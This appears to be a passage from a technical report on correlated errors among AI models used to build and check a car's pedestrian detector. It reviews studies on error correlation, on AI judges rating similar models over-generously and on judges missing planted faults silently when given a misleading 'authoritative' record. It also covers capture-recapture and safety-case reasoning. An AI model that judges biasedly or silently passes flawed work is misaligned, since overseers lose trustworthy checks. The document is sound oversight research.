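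Two models that are each right 90% of the time and agree on 85% of questions have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 81.3%, so their similarity is (0.85 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), about 0.2. Two models that are each right half the time and agree on 60% of questions have an expected agreement of 33.3% and a similarity of 0.4. The second pair agrees less often but is more alike in its mistakes. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so an answer given a 51% probability counts differently from one given 99%.

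Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which covers 18 models from six families, stronger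 dependence between models was also associated with over-generous judging. A judge's bias towards itself therefore also extends to models that make similar mistakes, whoever built them.

### Comparisons with human judges

A human checker is more independent than a second model only if people's errors are less correlated than models' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, claims that they are much less correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro compares these with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

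The comparison doesn't work because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. Two people who answer 50% to everything have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, although neither has copied the other or made any particular mistake.

More realistic forecasters have the same problem. Suppose half the events happen. For an event that will happen, each of two forecasters tosses a coin and says either 80% or 40%. For one that won't, each says either 60% or 20%. The coin tosses are separate, so the forecasters have nothing in common except some ability to predict the outcome. Their errors average −0.4 for events that happen and +0.4 for events that don't. This difference, which both forecasters share, contributes 0.16 to the variance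 of each one's errors, and the coin tosses add 0.04. The correlation is therefore 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, which is within the range Spiro found. Their average squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the three models.

The models may well share real mistakes, but a correlation of 0.8 doesn't prove that they do. One could fix this by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would give zero for the coin-tossing forecasters. A fair comparison with humans would also need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Kim and colleagues' résumé data have a similar weakness, because each model's error on a résumé is its rating minus the same human rating.

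*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) makes a better comparison. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for correlated tests, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. On this and two similar data sets, the models' correlations were 0.33 to 0.39, while the published figures for people imply about 0.08 to 0.16.

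People were more independent than the models on the same questions, though the method favours people. The answer most people chose was counted as correct, so the most common human answer could never be wrong. Kohli also treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the human figures come from random draws from their pooled labels.

### Whether hard questions explain the similarity

Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts correlated errors whenever some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) asked how much correlation remains after accounting for difficulty. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study with Kim.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. The correlations shrank sharply, and some turned from strongly positive to slightly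 negative.

But the method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions it affects just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by first analyzing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed to have almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. For HELM, they conclude that the data can't settle the matter. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them, not which subjects they were good at, and they take this as evidence of some real similarity.

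Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. If the nine models' errors had been independent, their majority vote should have reached 94% accuracy, but it reached 72%. Difficulty for people explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. The two findings are compatible if many items are hard for models in general but not for people. A kneeling figure beside a parked car might be one example.

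If both models miss the kneeling person, the fault goes undetected whatever the cause, but the cause does affect the choice of remedy. If a scene is hard for every observer, changing the checker won't help much. If it is hard only for AI models, a person might catch the fault where a model from another developer would not.

### Shared seeds, prompts and answer letters

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested another explanation for patterns in errors. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, the questions that need it should tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together. Ali looked for groups of questions whose results were linked more closely than a model's overall skill would explain.

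In the first test, one model at a time answered the same questions 30 to 100 times. When each answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices), none of the 12 runs showed such a group. Groups appeared in all three runs where every question in a round shared a seed or a set of worked examples. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so the experimental set-up must have caused the groups.

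Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models from ten families, moving the options so that each correct answer appeared once under every letter. The strongest pattern was tied to the answer's letter rather than to the question. Most of it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, a marginal pattern remained, which depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

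This weakens any argument that takes clusters of right and wrong answers as evidence of shared gaps in knowledge. The clusters Jo and colleagues found on Hugging Face could partly reflect such habits, since related models may prefer the same letters. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates might also be somewhat too high, because two models that guess "A" when unsure will often choose the same wrong answer. But letter preference poorly explains why Kim and colleagues found the most agreement among accurate models, since the model with the most lopsided answers was also the least accurate of Ali's 24.

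Several other results don't depend on answer letters. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.399. The agent-written programs that used the wrong circle had no options to choose from. Ali didn't measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, and none of the 24 models Ali tested had more than about 22 billion parameters.

If the carmaker's tools start every session with the same seed or the same worked examples, they may reintroduce the dependence that a fresh session was supposed to remove.

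### Models released in 2026

The strongest recent models seem to make more similar errors than older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs, with the order of the answers randomised. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

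Adding three Gemini models allowed a comparison by developer. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. This is weak evidence about developers in general, because only one developer had more than one model in the comparison. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for how difficult each pair was for five smaller models. The correlation among the strong models hardly changed on this data set, so they share more than a tendency to fail where weaker models fail.

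The correlation between a strong model and one of the smaller ones was only 0.07, but the smaller models were wrong on about a third of all pairs. At the study's average error rates, a smaller model would still be wrong on roughly 43% of the pairs that a strong model gets wrong, compared with 48% for a strong model from another developer. The smaller model's higher error rate cancels most of the benefit of the low correlation.

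In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for questions that every model gets wrong. The largest comparison included 67 models from 21 developers, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so pairwise figures can understate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty reference answers, which would make every model look wrong.

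When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. The multiple-choice version had largely hidden these shared failures, presumably because in a large group at least one model will guess correctly.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller, exploratory check that included Claude Opus 4.7. Models from different developers again made the same confident errors more often than expected by chance.

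### How much independence a change of developer buys

Four studies give separate error correlations for models of the same family or developer and for models of different ones.

| Study | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier questions from several subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
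| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The last two rows come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). They had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. They measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. With the first classifier, the rate was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the second, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9% respectively. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the rate depended far more on which models were paired than on whether they came from the same family. Among models of similar size, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically significant.

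They explain this with a formula like the one for a builder and a checker, but with the covariance written in terms of the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the errors, ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the builder and the checker are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and changing the checker's developer lowers ρ from 0.45 to 0.40. The chance that the checker misses one of the builder's failures falls from about 51% to 46%. If their errors were independent, it would be 10%. A checker that is wrong on 5% of inputs would miss about 42% of the builder's failures, even if ρ were 0.56. With these numbers, the carmaker gains more from a better checker than from a different developer, which fits Sion and April's result with the Claude and GPT testers.

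Using a different model may help more than using a different developer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. These errors, like Spiro's, are all calculated from the true answer, which can itself make them correlate. But models' average errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the quantity, so the true answer doesn't account for all of the similarity.

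The most favourable evidence comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several answers to each question, and either DeepSeek or a consensus of models from other families chose among them. The consensus scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, by 1.4 to 20 percentage points, and tied on the seventh. This is a good reason not to let a model check its own answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of family, because the experiment compared several models with one.

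Using a model from a different developer therefore makes errors slightly more independent, but not reliably. It typically lowers a correlation of about 0.4 or 0.5 by 0.02 to 0.1. That may be worth having if the second model is at least as good a checker and costs little more, but it is far too small to justify multiplying the two error rates.

### From wrong answers to missing tests

All these correlations describe how models answer questions someone else chose, but a tester must first choose the questions. Two models might both recognise a kneeling person in any photograph, and so show no shared error, yet both leave kneeling people out of a list of test scenes. Conversely, two models that make similar mistakes in mathematics might list quite different scenes, especially if each list is long, and only one list has to include a kneeling person for that case to be tested.

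Song's experiment with planted errors is a little closer to testing, because the reviewers had to find the errors without being told where to look. When one model did two reviews, both reviews found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. When different models did the two reviews, the figure was 37% to 46%. That suggests a modest difference in what models notice, but a difference in skill also reduces overlap. The planted errors were also all in material the reviewers could read, unlike a missing test scene.

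Researchers could measure omissions directly at fairly low cost. They could give the one-sentence pedestrian requirement to models from several developers, have each model write a hundred separate lists of test scenes, and compare the lists with accident records. If most of the lists from every developer left out people changing a wheel, using a second developer's model would offer little protection against that omission, even if its other answers were very different.

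## Which kinds of diversity restore independence

A carmaker can separate a checker from a builder by using another developer's model, but it can also change what the checker sees, where the test data come from, who supplies the right answers or how the checking works. In the formula for undetected failures, some of these changes lower the carried-over term, E[Cov(failure, miss | x)], and others lower the shared-difficulty term, Cov(θ, ν).

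### A fresh session

A fresh session affects only the carried-over term. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments, it raised fault detection from about 14% to 25%, as long as the session did not contain the faulty code.

Other documents can do as much harm as code. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four AI judges compared texts that contained 24 planted faults, then compared them again with a record that lacked the relevant links. When the prompt presented this record as authoritative, Gemini caught 1 fault instead of 23, GPT-5.5 caught 9 instead of 23, Claude caught 9 instead of 17, and Gemma caught none instead of 13. When a judge missed a fault, its reply never mentioned the conflict between the record and the texts.

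In the pedestrian example, the agent's breakdown of the requirement is this kind of record. A model that would have listed kneeling people unprompted might omit them after reading an official-looking list without them. The checker's session should therefore contain the original requirement and the means to run the component. It should leave out the breakdown, the code and the builder's test report, and doing so takes almost no effort.

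### Another model or another method

A model from another family should lower Cov(θ, ν), but error correlations typically fall by only 0.02 to 0.1. Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched companies' annual reports for debt-covenant thresholds (financial limits that a loan agreement sets for the borrower). Other models then read 220 of the reports in which all four had found nothing, and found a threshold in 16. The study estimates that all four systems missed the threshold in one in eight of the reports that state one. The misses probably came from which passages the systems received or how they applied the definition, since in none of the 16 had the systems simply overlooked a clause they were given. A fifth model in the same set-up would have had the same trouble.

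People may add more to a list of test scenes than a second model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how AI models and human experts described the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. A model's answer often combined points from several experts, so one model could write a good first list of scenes. A second model would probably repeat much of that list, and a road-safety specialist would be more likely to add new scenes.

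A different method of checking can help more than a different model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared AI reviewers with its own scanner, which analyses code without running it. The scanner's findings were the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of them in ten of 17 classes of fault and none in four others. This comparison can't show what the scanner misses, and Snyk has a commercial interest in the result. But if a reviewer finds nothing in a class of faults, running it again is unlikely to help much.

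The data on railway-signalling programs show the same pattern without a vendor's involvement. Littlewood and colleagues separated faults involving train routes from all the others. People who read the code missed 70% of the route faults and 33% of the others, while people who ran tests missed 29% and 55%. Reading was the better method overall, but across both programs, two rounds of reading would leave 24.4% of the faults, while one round of reading and one of testing would leave 18.9%.

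Changing the AI model may not count as changing the method. Ron and colleagues concluded that different agents, models and programming languages did not amount to fundamentally different ways of writing the launch-interceptor program. Cloudflare still prefers to use several models to look for security faults, because it expects one model to examine code the same way each time.

### Withheld real data

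Real photographs lower the shared-difficulty term because the generator doesn't influence which people appear in them. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification scheme from the testing company TÜV Austria that relies on such data. The developer must define the operating domain statistically and meet minimum performance levels that depend on the risk. The component must then pass a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

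Random sampling can bring in kneeling people even if nobody has thought of them. But the component would still pass on its overall rate of 97.6%, so somebody has to look at the misses. In 3,000 random encounters, 15 of them with kneeling people, it would miss about 13 or 14 of the 15 and about 60 of the others. An engineer who sorted the misses by posture would notice that kneeling people make up 0.5% of the sample but 18% of the misses.

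Real data can also inherit the generating model's blind spot if that model selects the footage. A model that fails to detect a kneeling person may discard the clip as an empty street. The carmaker should choose recording times and places at random and keep all the footage. Even then, a sample from one summer in one city provides little information about winter elsewhere.

### Expected answers from people and instruments

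Real photographs still need correct labels. Labels from people or instruments lower the shared-difficulty term, because they don't depend on what the generating model can recognise. They also remove carried-over context if the labeller hasn't seen the model's output.

Human labels contain errors too, but they can reveal errors that agreement between models hides. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* describes an earlier test in which two experts judged whether 100 quotations had kept their meaning after rewording. The experts disagreed on 17. Two language models agreed on 86, but in six of those cases both experts had chosen a different answer, so the models were probably wrong.

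Having people correct a model's labels is cheaper than having them label images from scratch, but it brings back carried-over context because they see the model's labels first. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, as something to consider when a person oversees a component. Lidar doesn't have this bias, but it may show only that something solid is beside the car. People could sensibly label images from scratch, then look again wherever lidar shows an object they didn't label.

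### Proof of stated properties

A formal proof shows by logic that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. It uses no test cases, so a blind spot in choosing them can't affect the result. Even the AI model that wrote the program can write the proof, because a separate, much simpler program can check each step. Shared difficulty then remains mainly in stating the property.

The carmaker could try to prove that its scoring script counts every missed person at 60 metres or less. If the script tests for "less than 60", the proof would fail and expose the fault. But if the model that wrote the script also writes the property to be proved as "less than 60", the proof will succeed and the fault will remain.

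Proof is much less useful for the detector itself, because nobody knows how to express "this image contains a kneeling person" as a formula about pixels. Properties that engineers can state exactly may leave out what matters. For example, Hawkins and colleagues give a requirement that every box the component draws be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that draws no box around a kneeling person can still meet this requirement.

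### Whether independence matters more than skill

Engineers have argued for decades about whether to spend money on diversity or on improving a single version. According to Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents of diverse software hold that better engineering of one version could bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity. Supporters reply that this is unproven and that diversity is feasible and obviously helpful. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability to some degree, but no agreement on how much.

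An invented example shows how both sides can be right. A component has 100 faults, 20 of them in a blind spot that the builder shares with its model family. A checker from the same family finds 95% of the ordinary faults and 5% of those in the blind spot. A weaker, unrelated checker finds 60% of each kind. The table assumes that two checkers work independently within each kind of fault.

| Checkers | Ordinary faults found, of 80 | Shared faults found, of 20 | Total |
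|---|---|---|---|
| One same-family | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| One unrelated | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Two same-family | 79.8 | 2.0 | 82 |
| One of each | 78.4 | 12.4 | 91 |

If the carmaker can afford only one checker, it should choose the more skilled, same-family one unless more than 39% of the faults lie in the shared blind spot. As a second checker, however, the unrelated one is better whenever the blind spot holds more than about 3% of the faults. With 20% in the blind spot, the first same-family checker leaves 23 faults, 19 of them in the blind spot. A second same-family checker would find about five of the 23, while the unrelated one would find about 14. The unrelated checker would need to find only 21% of the faults inside the blind spot and 21% of those outside it to be as useful as a second same-family checker.

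The figure of 82 is probably too high. Some ordinary faults are harder to find than others, so two similar checkers tend to miss the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues tried a similar shortcut with the railway data, treating all faults in a class as equally hard to find. It predicted that two rounds of reading would leave 20.7% of the faults, but the full data gave 24.4%. For one round of each method, the two calculations gave almost the same result, 18.8% and 18.9%.

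However, a road-safety specialist or a random sample of real streets is a better candidate for the unrelated checker in the table than another developer's model, which should not be treated as unrelated. If that model found 90% of the ordinary faults and 15% of the shared ones, adding it would raise the total to only 83.

### Measuring the dependence that remains

The size of a shared blind spot is an empirical question, and there are three practical ways to investigate it.

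One method is to plant known faults and record which checkers miss them. The carmaker can plant a fault in a trained component by leaving one class of people out of the training data. It might train 40 versions of the detector, one without people in wheelchairs, another without people carrying ladders, and so on. Each checker then tests all 40 without knowing which class each version lacks.

Suppose the builder's model misses 16 of the 40 omissions and an outside checker misses 20. If their misses were independent, they would have about eight in common. If they have 14 in common, the covariance of their misses is 14/40 − (16/40 × 20/40), or 0.15, and the outside checker has caught only two of the 16 omissions that the builder's model missed. Running each checker several times would show how much of this overlap was due to chance.

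The omissions should come from accident records, because a list written by the generating model could leave out that model's blind spots. Planted faults reveal dependence only between two checkers. To measure dependence between the builder and a checker, the carmaker needs faults that the builder actually made, which it can find with an outside reference such as labelled photographs.

Another method is to train a detector on each generator's images, then score every detector on every generator's test set. The detection rates in this table are invented.

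| Detector's training images | Generator A's test | Generator B's test | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From generator A | 98% | 91% | 89% |
| From generator B | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| Real photographs | 94% | 93% | 95% |

Each detector does best on its own generator's test. The average home advantage is

½ [(98 − 91) + (97 − 90)] = 7 percentage points

Comparing the generators in both directions cancels out any general difference in the quality of the detectors or the difficulty of the tests. A large home advantage is a clear sign that a score on the generator's own test is too high. A small home advantage is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because if both generators omit kneeling people, every detector can score well on both tests. The column for real photographs is meant to catch omissions the generators share.

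The third method, capture-recapture, estimates how many faults nobody has found. Biologists devised it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how it applies to people who inspect a document for faults. If two inspectors find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

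N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

If nearly all the finds are the same, the formula implies that few faults remain. But that could also mean that both inspectors are looking in the same places. If p₁ and p₂ are the inspectors' average chances of finding a fault, and Cov is the covariance between those chances across faults, the expected overlap is N(p₁p₂ + Cov). Substituting this into the formula gives approximately

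N̂ = N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + Cov)

A positive covariance therefore makes the estimate too low. In the invented case with 100 faults, each same-family checker finds 77, and about 72 of these are the same. The estimate is 77 × 77 / 72.25, or about 82. The two checkers have already found about 82 faults between them, so the estimate implies that almost none are left, but 18 remain. With one same-family checker and one unrelated checker, the expected overlap is 46.2 and the estimate is 77 × 60 / 46.2, or 100, which is correct. The covariance is zero in this case because the unrelated checker finds both classes of fault equally easily.

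Real inspections show a similar bias. Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method on requirements documents and found that the estimates were generally too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Even that version can't count faults that every inspector is almost certain to miss, because such faults hardly affect the overlap.

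Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count cases of a disease from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to the other registers. The review recommends at least three sources, because testing whether two are dependent requires a third. For the carmaker, the third source should be people or real data, not another session of the same model.

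False alarms cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because they add to one checker's count but rarely to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which one of the two lists is complete and correct. If only 80% of the items on the other list are real, the estimate is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the true number. An engineer should therefore confirm each fault before counting it.

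*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites an attempt to count label errors with several AI judges. The attempt produced valid ranges that were too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found. For generated tests, capture-recapture is most useful as a warning to keep looking when it estimates that many faults remain, since a low estimate from related checkers is a poor reason to stop.

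### Stating partial independence in a safety case

A safety case doesn't have to call a checker either independent or not. Hardware engineers have long used a beta-factor model for parts that are only partly independent. Two pumps might each fail for their own reasons, but a flood would stop both. If each pump fails with probability p, and a fraction β (beta) of its failures come from causes that stop both pumps, then

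P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the pumps fail together with probability 0.00059, about six times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent.

For a builder and a checker, β can stand for the share of the builder's failures that the checker is bound to miss. If m is the checker's miss rate on the rest, then

P(undetected failure) = P(builder fails) × [β + (1 − β)m]

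Suppose a component fails on 2% of inputs, β is 0.2 and m is 0.05. The undetected failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.24, or 0.0048. Assuming independence would give 0.001. The safety case could then claim that the check catches 76% of failures, rather than 95%, and cite the experiment that supports the value of β.

Engineers often use values of β between 1% and 10% for hardware, but these values can't be used to estimate β for AI models. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of strong 2026 models, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, which would mean a β above 50%. The carmaker has to measure β for its own builder and checker, and a small experiment gives an imprecise estimate. Even if the checker caught 20 out of 20 of the builder's real faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

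A safety case can also combine different kinds of evidence for the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed an argument with two "legs" for the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg was a test of 4,602 demands without a failure, which could mislead if the oracle was wrong. The other was a formal proof that the system met its specification, which could mislead if the specification itself was wrong. They measured doubt as the probability that the claim is false despite the evidence.

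In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and both together left 0.045. This is a useful improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. The example is also more favourable than its description suggests. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle as 0.075, but the probabilities they list make it −0.075. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 17.5% under independence. With a covariance of +0.075, that chance would be 25%, and their formula would give a combined doubt of about 0.09. This is closer to what happens when one AI model writes both the specification and the expected answers from the same misreading.

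Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence, even if its result is favourable and would raise confidence on its own. In their example, an assessor starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

This happens because the assessor thinks that fewer than 1% of systems are perfect, so a proof of perfection should rarely succeed if the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright also make the cautious assumption that any system would pass a proof against an incorrect specification. A successful proof therefore raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. They concede that some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors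 would face this problem. But the reasoning does apply to generated tests. If a detector scored 100% on test images of dark, foggy streets, a sensible engineer would wonder whether the images were too easy.

### A verification plan for the pedestrian detector

The carmaker could keep the agent as its builder and still get a much more independent check. The plan below gives the agent's model only checking tasks where a blind spot would do limited harm. The estimates of work in the plan are rough guesses.

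| Task | Who does it and how | Blind spots it addresses | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| List kinds of pedestrian | Two road-safety specialists use accident records before seeing the agent's breakdown. Another developer's model then adds to the list in a fresh session | A narrow reading of the requirement | One week |
| Test on a random real sample | Cars record 3,000 encounters at random times and places. Two people label each one from a blank image, with lidar as a cross-check | Classes nobody listed, unrealistic images and wrong labels | 300 hours of labelling, plus driving |
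| Test rare classes | Staff photograph at least 59 different people in each rare class on the list | Classes too rare for the random sample | One or two days per class |
| Search for failures | The agent's generator and a second one vary posture, light and weather. People confirm each failure | Combinations too rare or dangerous to film | Several days of computing |
| Prove properties of the scoring and labelling code | An engineer writes the properties, and a model may write the proofs | Errors in distances and counting rules | Two weeks |
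| Measure dependence | Each checker tests 40 detectors with planted omissions | An unjustified value of β | Two weeks of computing |

The number 59 comes from the same calculation as the 30,000 passed tests. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, 59 detections in a row give 95% confidence that the component meets the 95% requirement for that class. The component in the example would miss about 53 of 59 kneeling people, so the fault would be obvious on the first day.

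The developers should then learn that the component misses people in low postures, but they should not see the photographs. After they retrain it, the checkers need new photographs of kneeling people and probably a new random sample. This makes real data the most expensive part of the plan, since the carmaker may have to pay for it several times. A generated test set costs far less to replace, so managers may be tempted to use one for the second round.

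If the carmaker can't afford the whole plan, it should start with the specialists' list, the fresh session and the photographs of rare classes. Together they take a few weeks of work and would have revealed the case of the kneeling person. The random sample takes more work, but only it could reveal a class missing from both the accident records and everyone's list.

### The objection that everything depends on one requirement

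Every task in the plan still starts from the carmaker's one-sentence requirement. Independent readers can correct the agent's misreading of that requirement, but reading it more carefully won't fix flaws in the requirement itself.

Some of the evidence can show that the wording is wrong. For example, it is unclear whether a child in a pushchair is a pedestrian. If the labellers follow a written definition that excludes the child, testing on real photographs won't reveal the mistake. If they instead mark every person they see, the carmaker can count how many fall outside the definition and decide whether to change it. Accident and near-miss reports help in the same way, because their writers describe who was hurt or nearly hurt, whatever the carmaker meant by "pedestrian".

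Other mistakes won't show up in any image. At 100 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 69 metres to stop. A detector that found every pedestrian at exactly 60 metres would meet a 60-metre requirement, but the car could still hit them. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the requirements given to a component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. Someone responsible for the whole car therefore has to check the 60-metre requirement against the car's brakes and driving speeds.
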